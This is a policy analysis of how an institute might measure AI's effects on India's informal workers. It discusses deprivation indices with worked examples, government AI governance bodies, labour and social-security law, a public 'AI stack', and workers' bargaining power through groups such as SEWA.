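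The study also shows why IHF should be careful when comparing countries. VanderWeele said in an interview, *The things that money can't buy* (Laine Perfas, 2026), that people with more financial security tend to find more meaning in life, but that richer countries report less meaning on average. Someone who looked only at the country averages might conclude that a higher income would make a tailor's life less meaningful, although the pattern among individuals is the opposite.

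### Counting what people lack

An average lets a high score in one part of life offset a low score in another, as India's results show. Sabina Alkire and James Foster proposed an alternative in *Counting and Multidimensional Poverty Measurement* (2011), and NITI Aayog already uses their method for India's national Multidimensional Poverty Index.

The method sets a minimum standard for each dimension, such as being able to raise 5,000 rupees in an emergency. Anyone below the standard is deprived in that dimension. Each dimension has a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and a person's score is the total weight of the dimensions in which she is deprived. If her score reaches a chosen cut-off, she counts as deprived overall. The index is H × A, where H is the share of people who are deprived overall and A is their average score.

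For example, five workers might lack 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 of IHF's four dimensions respectively. With equal weights, each dimension counts for 0.25, so a cut-off of two dimensions is a score of 0.5.

| Worker | Lacks | Score with equal weights | Score if economic security has half the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopkeeper | Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Tailor | Economic security | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Clerk | Agency, dignity | 0.50 | 0.33 |
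| Driver | Agency, dignity, capability | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Labourer | All four | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With equal weights, the clerk, the driver and the labourer count as deprived, so H is 3/5, or 0.6. Their average score, A, is (0.5 + 0.75 + 1)/3, or 0.75. The index is 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45, which means the three lack 9 of the 20 things that five people could lack in total.

Multiplying by A makes the index rise when a deprived person's life gets worse. If the clerk also lost economic security, H would stay at 0.6, but A would rise to 0.83 and the index to 0.50. IHF wants an index of flourishing, so it could subtract this index from 1, which gives 0.55 for the five workers before the clerk's loss. The Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index, which development agencies use to compare women's control over farming and income, includes a measure built this way.

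If economic security instead gets half the weight and the other three dimensions get a sixth each, with the cut-off still at 0.5, the tailor counts as deprived and the clerk no longer does. H is still 0.6, but A falls to 0.67 and the index falls from 0.45 to 0.40, even though nobody's life has changed. The same weights would have raised the index from 0.45 to 0.50 if the clerk and the driver had lacked economic security instead of agency, and the tailor had lacked dignity instead of economic security.

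The cut-off matters as much. With equal weights, counting everyone who lacks at least one dimension gives an index of 0.50, and counting only those who lack three or more gives 0.35.

### Objections to an index

Choosing the weights means deciding how much dignity is worth compared with being able to pay the rent, and no statistical test can settle that. Measuring income alone is also a choice of weights, since it gives everything else a weight of zero. IHF could ask workers what they value. The Global Flourishing Study asked its participants a question like this between surveys, as Padgett and colleagues describe. IHF could also publish the index under several sets of weights, so that readers can see whether a finding, such as farmers doing better than artisans, depends on the weights chosen.

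A more basic worry is that people get used to hardship and stop complaining about it. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), Sen describes a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, that asked widows and widowers about their health. Widows were among the most deprived people in Bengal, yet only 2.5% of them said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with nearly half of the widowers.

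A panel can miss changes in workers' lives because people adapt to them. A tailor who loses income may rate her life lower at first, then return to her old rating while still poorer. If her income rises, she may get used to that too and rate her life as she did before. Sen instead asks what people can do, for example whether a woman can see a doctor when she is ill. These questions are harder to answer from habit, but they let researchers decide what a good life requires. It therefore seems best to ask both kinds of question and look into cases where the answers disagree. A poor woman who says she is content may have given up hope, or she may be content because she has a loving family.

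For an institute that aims to raise incomes, the most important objection is that one number can hide a loss of income. The tailor in the table has no economic security, but with equal weights this adds nothing to the index because she lacks only one dimension. If the shopkeeper lost his economic security too, the index would stay at 0.45. It also wouldn't change if the labourer lost half his earnings, because he is already below the minimum. Some versions of Alkire and Foster's method also measure how far below the minimum people are, but these need more detailed data.

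A worker's average score can also stay the same when part of her life gets worse. If her answers to both financial questions in the Global Flourishing Study fell from 6 to 3, a rise of 0.6 in each of her other ten answers would leave her overall score unchanged. *Differences in Multi-Dimensional Well-Being Among Factory Workers* reports that workers in Mexico scored over a point higher than American workers on the index without finances, but averaged only 3.06 out of 10 for financial and material stability.

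IHF can remedy this by publishing workers' inflation-adjusted incomes in rupees and the result for each dimension beside the index. The index is still useful because a single figure is easier to remember and attracts more attention from ministers and newspapers. The counting method also shows how many people lack several things at once, which four separate averages can't do.

Like the chilli farmers' earnings in Telangana, the index could change for reasons unrelated to AI. Roy and Das Sarma cite a 2024 International Labour Organization report that found women accounted for much of a recent rise in self-employment and unpaid family work. The rise began before informal workers had much access to AI, and it could easily continue for the same reasons.

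Interviewing only a sample of workers also introduces error. If IHF interviewed 2,000 workers, 20 to a village, and found an H of 0.6, the margin of error would be about three percentage points either way, assuming neighbours are as similar as in the earlier calculation for the Livelihoods Lab. For a group of 200 tailors, it would be about seven points even if each lived in a different village.

Comparing workers who use AI with similar workers who don't would help somewhat to estimate AI's effect. Suppose the deprivation index falls from 0.45 to 0.40 among users and from 0.45 to 0.41 among non-users. AI explains perhaps 0.01 of the improvement, and possibly none, because people who take up a new tool might have had a better year anyway. IHF could estimate the effect more reliably by adding the index questions to the Livelihoods Lab's randomised trials.

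## How could the evidence change policy, and what say will workers have?

India's government has yet to make several decisions about AI and work, and good evidence could affect some of them. Workers have little say in those decisions so far. The members of the main advisory bodies named in news reports include officials, academics and industry associations, but no workers' organisation. IHF has not announced any seats for workers in its own governance either.

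IHF calls its policy programme Policy and Narrative, which suggests that it wants to press governments and also change how people talk about AI and jobs. The second aim is closer to campaigning than to research. IHF plans an advisory network in the Global South but does not appear to have named any members.

*LIRNEasia leads new Asia Observatory on Responsible AI Innovations for Development* (Perera, 2026) describes similar work already under way, a three-year programme that will produce evidence for AI policy in South and Southeast Asia. Four organisations launched it in February with Canadian and British public money. IHF's network would add something if members tried the same tool in several countries, since nobody yet knows whether the Kenyan results for small businesses would hold in India.

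### Who decides on AI and jobs

AIGEG, created by a government order dated 13 April 2026, has the clearest duty to plan for AI's effects on jobs. IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw chairs it. According to Tech Observer's *Centre forms AI governance body to assess job impact, frame policy*, the members include the government's chief economic adviser and principal scientific adviser, the head of NITI Aayog, a national security official, and the top civil servants for telecommunications, economic affairs, and science and technology. The reports name nobody from the labour ministry, but they may be incomplete, because Tech Observer mentions secretaries from six departments and names only four.

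Business Standard's *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies, tech oversight* lists two academics on the expert committee that advises AIGEG, from the technology institutes in Madras and Gandhinagar. The other members it lists represent Nasscom, the Data Security Council of India and the hardware makers' association. S. Krishnan, who welcomed IHF's launch, chairs this committee and convenes AIGEG, so the institute has a friendly contact in both. NDTV Profit points out that state governments have no seat, though they already use AI in welfare, farming, policing and education.

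AIGEG must assess AI's effects on workers in advance and plan for those who lose out, accounting for informal work and regional differences. As part of a ten-year roadmap, it will map which jobs AI may automate, augment or create, and where, according to NDTV Profit's *Govt Sets Up High-Level AI Governance Group to Steer Policy, Jobs Impact*.

It will also sort uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer". Rediff lists the criteria as data, skills, legal frameworks and "capacity for labour adjustment", which presumably means how easily displaced workers could find other work. A crop-disease assistant in Marathi might qualify for "deploy". A chatbot that replaced call-centre agents in a town with few other office jobs might belong under "defer" even if it worked perfectly. It is unclear what "defer" would mean in practice, because the government can postpone its own purchases, but a private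 company could go ahead unless a law or regulator stopped it.

These criteria measure whether India is ready for a tool. A tool could meet all of them and still lower some people's incomes, so AIGEG could make the most use of IHF's results if it added a criterion for what happens to the poorest users.

AIGEG has published little since April. That month, *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026) reported that the group would argue for a unified legal framework. Business Standard added that it would direct money to selected uses that could show results within 12 to 18 months, prioritizing health care, agriculture and education. By early December, the group did not appear to have published a map of jobs at risk, a transition plan or a sorted list of AI uses. Mint's *AI governance* (2026) counts the group's creation as progress but says its effectiveness will depend on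 whether its recommendations are carried out.

The next chance for evidence to influence policy is the IT ministry's consultation paper on AI regulation. On 8 October Vaishnaw promised it within a month. On 23 October he said it would appear in the coming weeks and would ask for views from "society, from citizens, from industries, and stakeholders", according to NDTV's *AI Law In India Soon?* (2026). In December officials told the Hindustan Times that they were still revising the paper to keep up with new AI models, and gave no release date. They had consulted academics and several companies.

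NDTV Profit's *AI Models May Need To Pass Tests Before Launch* reports that the public may get 60 days to comment and that the government is considering a law in the Budget Session, which usually begins around the end of January. Even if a paper were published for comment in mid-December, the comment period would run until mid-February. If IHF started a trial now and measured profits a year later, it could hardly have results before 2028.

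IHF will therefore have to rely on other people's studies in this consultation. It could also ask for rules that would make better evidence available later, such as requiring large IT companies to report how many graduates they hire. Officials told the Hindustan Times that the framework would set general principles and leave detailed rules to each sector's regulator, so IHF should have later chances to influence those rules.

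### Spending, dismissals and social security

The IndiaAI Mission has a budget of 103.7 billion rupees and will make some of its choices before a law is passed. Aryan reports in *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days* that the government will draw up a list of approved companies, and only these will be able to bid for AI projects from central and state departments. The government could require a company that sells advice to farmers to show what happened to farmers' profits, as well as how accurately its model answers questions. A strict requirement would favour big companies that can pay for trials. It would be fairer to ask companies with new products for proof that people use them, and to require a trial before the government spends millions on a product.

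Evidence could also inform training policy. In August, Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced a target of training 10 million young people in AI-related skills within a year, according to Mint. The Indian Express column that called for a national observatory argues that generic AI certificates are no substitute for knowledge of a field, and that training gives people access to existing jobs without creating new ones. It recommends paid apprenticeships. IHF could compare certificate courses with apprenticeships by offering places at random and tracking what the trainees earn a year later.

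For employees, the main laws are four labour codes that replaced 29 older laws in November 2025. One of them, the Industrial Relations Code, requires employers to give workers 21 days' notice before improving equipment or methods in a way likely to make some of them redundant. Employers must also pay 15 days' wages into a reskilling fund for each worker they retrench (dismiss as surplus), which is about 7,500 rupees for a clerk earning 15,000 rupees a month.

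IHF's observatory could find out whether the payment is enough. If clerks who lost their jobs to AI typically needed five months to find similar work, it would cover about a tenth of their lost wages. The observatory might also find that the law is wrong to tie support to dismissal. An IT company that hires fewer graduates dismisses nobody, so it gives no notice and pays nothing into the fund. A self-employed tailor whose customers leave gets nothing either.

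The Code on Social Security covers platform workers, such as delivery riders and app-based drivers. Their companies must contribute between 1% and 2% of annual turnover to a fund, capped at 5% of what they pay these workers. A company with a turnover of 10 billion rupees that pays 100,000 riders a total of 3 billion would owe between 100 million and 150 million rupees a year, or 1,000 to 1,500 rupees per rider. That could buy some accident insurance but only a small pension.

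The government has to choose the rate, the benefits and who qualifies. Draft rules from December 2025 would require 90 days' work in a year with one company, or 120 days across several. A beautician who worked two days a week, or 104 days a year, would qualify if she worked for one app but not if she split those days equally between two. Interviews with the same workers over a year would show how many are excluded this way, and whether most of them are women working part-time.

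### Should India build a public "AI stack"?

Venkatesan wants the state to provide AI as well as regulate it. He proposed to Urs a public AI infrastructure, which he calls an "AI stack", modelled on UPI and India's other shared digital services. With UPI, a customer of one bank can use almost any payment app to pay a customer of another, because the banks and apps all follow the same rules.

A public stack makes most sense where companies see few paying customers. Speech recognition for Bhojpuri is expensive to build but cheap to share, so one public system could serve a hundred small apps. The government already has some of the parts, including a translation platform called Bhashini and public datasets offered through AIKosh. In February it planned to launch an education version, the Bharat Bodhan AI Foundation, which IIT Madras incubated. Koul (2026), in *Centre to formally launch IIT-Madras's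 Bharat Bodhan AI on Thursday*, describes it as modelled on UPI.

The stack could also help with the problem of middlemen. If the tailor could take her customer reviews and sales records to a rival marketplace, her current one would find it harder to raise its fees.

Computing costs look manageable. Under the IndiaAI Mission, companies supply GPUs, the chips that run AI models, for about 115 rupees an hour each, Aryan reports. If one chip can answer 1,000 spoken questions an hour (an invented figure) and 100 million people ask five questions a day, the answers would take 500,000 chip-hours a day and cost 21 billion rupees a year, about a fifth of the mission's whole budget. With perfectly even demand, the service would occupy about 21,000 of the more than 45,000 chips that Mint says were available by June. Real demand has peaks, so it would need more.

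The comparison with UPI has two weaknesses. A payments system becomes more useful to each person as others join, but a farmer's question about a diseased leaf gets much the same answer whether or not his neighbour uses the app. India would also have less control over an AI stack than it has over UPI. NDTV Profit notes that a few global companies dominate computing and AI models. In the mission's first round of bidding, two Nvidia products accounted for 77% of the chips.

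Public infrastructure doesn't necessarily prevent private dominance. Google Pay and Walmart-controlled PhonePe together handle roughly four-fifths of payments on UPI, India's instant payment system. The Open Network for Digital Commerce, a government-backed attempt to do for online shopping what UPI did for payments, lost retail orders after it cut the incentives it paid.

The stack is in some tension with IHF's own theory. If the obstacle is diffusion rather than capability, cheaper AI models will not reach many more workers. The stack's value therefore depends on what goes into it. Dialect speech recognition and portable sales records address problems that informal workers have. A public chatbot that competes with free commercial ones seems much less useful.

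### From one finding to a decision

Suppose the Livelihoods Lab tests an AI business adviser with Indian traders, and profits rise by 15% in the stronger half and fall by 10% in the weaker half, roughly as they did in Kenya. Stronger traders who had been making 14,000 rupees a month would gain 2,100, and weaker traders who had been making 6,000 would lose 600.

A ministry that offered the tool to 100,000 such traders would raise their total profits by 75 million rupees a month but leave 50,000 of them worse off.

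The ministry could instead offer the tool only to traders who look strong on a short questionnaire. If the questionnaire classifies four traders in five correctly, 40,000 strong traders and 10,000 weak ones get the tool. Total profits rise by 78 million rupees, slightly more than before, and a fifth as many people lose money. But public money then goes mainly to better-off traders, who may take customers from the rest. The ministry would need something else for the weaker half, perhaps a human coach or a tool that only keeps accounts, and it should test that too.

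Several organisations could act on such a finding, with very different powers.

| Organisation | What it could do |
|---|---|
| AIGEG | Classify open-ended business advisers as "pilot" until a version stops harming weaker traders |
| IT ministry | Require approved suppliers to report results separately for poorer users |
| State governments | Offer the tool through self-help groups, with coaches, and choose the first groups by lottery |
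| Labour ministry | Invite traders on its e-Shram register to join a follow-up survey |
| GAME | Turn off pricing advice in its own tools and see whether losses stop |
| Workers' organisations | Warn members, and press the supplier to change the tool |

GAME could probably act fastest because it doesn't need anyone's permission. The states could reach the most people. AIGEG has the widest remit, but its influence depends on whether ministries follow its classifications. NITI Aayog, whose proposed mission would bring AI to informal workers, could also use the result in its pilots.

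### Better tools or more bargaining power?

In the example, traders are only users of a tool that other people chose. Many labour advocates think this is the wrong place to start. According to LIRNEasia's account of a policy dialogue on labour justice, its chief executive, Helani Galpaya, raised concerns about who captures the value from AI. Other participants warned that algorithms that influence access to work can reinforce existing inequalities. The Indian Express column proposes a say for workers in the terms on which companies adopt AI, and a parliamentary committee that hears from them regularly.

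Garment workers near Delhi sewed with cameras on their heads to help train robots. They needed to be able to refuse, or to insist on a share of what their recordings were worth, not a better tool.

Suppose a robotics company wants to film 500 workers for 160 hours each and will pay 200 rupees per hour of video. The recordings are worth 16 million rupees, or 32,000 per worker, more than two months' wages for someone on 15,000 a month. One worker who refuses has almost no bargaining power because the company still gets 99.8% of its video. If all 500 refuse together, it gets nothing and has a reason to offer more. (The prices are invented, but the difference between refusing alone and refusing together doesn't depend on them.)

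Data law helps these workers only a little. India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 lets employers use staff data for employment purposes without consent. Training another company's robots probably falls outside that exception and would require the factory to get consent that is free, specific and informed. But a sewing-machine operator may not feel free to refuse her supervisor. The act gives her no right to payment, and it may not cover video that shows only hands and cloth if nobody can identify her. The rules of November 2025 gave companies 18 months to comply with most of their duties. A better rule for such recordings would require the buyer to state its purpose, pay the worker directly and negotiate with a group that workers choose.

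Even a good deal would leave many people out. If workers at one factory hold out for more money, the company can film at another. A self-employed tailor who later loses customers to the robots would have had no part in the negotiations. Payment for data can't protect her, so she would need social security that doesn't depend on having an employer.

Research on workers already managed by algorithms supports the critics' concern about power. *Fairwork India Ratings 2024*, by researchers in Bengaluru and Oxford, gave 11 Indian platforms scores out of ten. None scored above six, and none could show that it recognised a collective body of workers. CeRAI's *Launches at the Conclave on AI Governance* describes an IIT Madras study of how software and human managers jointly control delivery riders and drivers. A better route-planning app might save a rider time, but he still could not challenge the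 software if it cut his pay or blocked his account.

Data workers have a similar problem. For *Whose AI Dream?* (2022), Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan interviewed 25 people in India who label data for AI, along with industry experts and AI developers. They concluded that the interests and priorities of people higher up dictate how labellers work. In an interview for Gupta's *AI Runs on Human Hands* (2026), the film-maker Aranya Sahay described finding rural and Adivasi (indigenous) women doing such work for some of the world's biggest companies. The work may still be the best job available in their village, as many of Karya's workers might say of theirs. A campaign that drove it away would hurt them, which is a reason to improve the terms rather than ban the work.

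Workers need more bargaining power as well as better tools. A tool that lets the tailor sell without a trader gives her some bargaining power, but she needs more to stop the marketplace from taking her gains through fees.

### Can workers bargain without an employer?

One reply to the labour critique is that most informal workers have no union or employer. On this view, bargaining rights would help a minority who already have some protection, while a useful app could reach a farmer next month.

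India's best-known counterexample is the Self Employed Women's Association (SEWA), a trade union for women such as street vendors, home-based garment workers and farm labourers. When Ela Bhatt founded it in Ahmedabad in 1972, officials at first refused to register it because its members had no employer to bargain with. SEWA replied that a union exists to unite workers, whether or not they have an employer. It now has more than three million members.

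SEWA's members have people to bargain with. Shortly before SEWA was founded, Bhatt wrote in a newspaper that cloth merchants were cheating the women who carried their goods. The merchants published a reply describing how fairly they paid. The women's organisers printed those claims on cards and gave them to the carriers, who could then hold the merchants to them.

Street vendors, who deal with the police and the city, have won a formal say in where they may trade. Under a 2014 law that SEWA and others campaigned for, elected vendors must hold at least 40% of the seats on the committees that help decide this. Many cities were slow to set up the committees, but the law shows that self-employed people can have elected representatives.

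The shopkeepers who wore cameras in the Bengaluru market had no employer who could order them to do it, but a company wanted their recordings. A vendors' association could have asked the company for prompt payment, a written contract and a say over later uses of the recordings, and could have told vendors in other markets what the company agreed to pay. Sellers on an online marketplace could bargain over fees in the same way, because losing most of a town's tailors might matter to the marketplace even though losing one would not.

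Workers sometimes act together even without an organisation. For *Scabs* (2019), Breza, Kaur and Krishnaswamy had 183 employers offer jobs to 502 informal day labourers in India. Unemployed workers would accept less than the usual wage in private, but rarely when other workers could see their choice. This informal agreement helps those who find work at the usual wage, though it may leave others without work.

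SEWA is also a good partner for trials. *Friendship at Work* (Field, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2016) reports a randomised trial of two days of business training for customers of SEWA's bank. The training increased women's business activity only if they could bring a friend, and those women also reported higher household incomes. An AI tool might also work better through a group like SEWA, which would be an argument for organising that even people uninterested in unions could accept.

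But after more than fifty years of organising, SEWA's three million members are less than 1% of India's informal workers. If AI helps thousands of distant farmers grow more and the price falls, a farmer who sells at auction has nobody to negotiate with. A mason who works for a different contractor every week has nobody either. For them, the column's proposal for portable social protection, or benefits that workers keep when they change jobs, is more useful than a place in negotiations. The reply is therefore right about many farmers and labourers, but mostly wrong about people who depend on a trader, a platform or a city government.

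IHF could show how worker representation might work, but it has not announced seats for workers on a board or other governing body. Venkatesan's July plan included civil society among its partners, which could mean SEWA, but did not mention unions. The promise to design demonstrations with workers gives them some influence over each tool, but no say in which tools IHF tests or whether it studies head-mounted cameras and marketplace fees as well as chatbots.

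Workers could raise such topics if IHF gave a few board seats to organisations that elect their own leaders. These organisations have interests too, and one might resist a tool that helped non-members undercut its members. IHF could limit that risk by giving them a vote on what it studies but no power over what it publishes.
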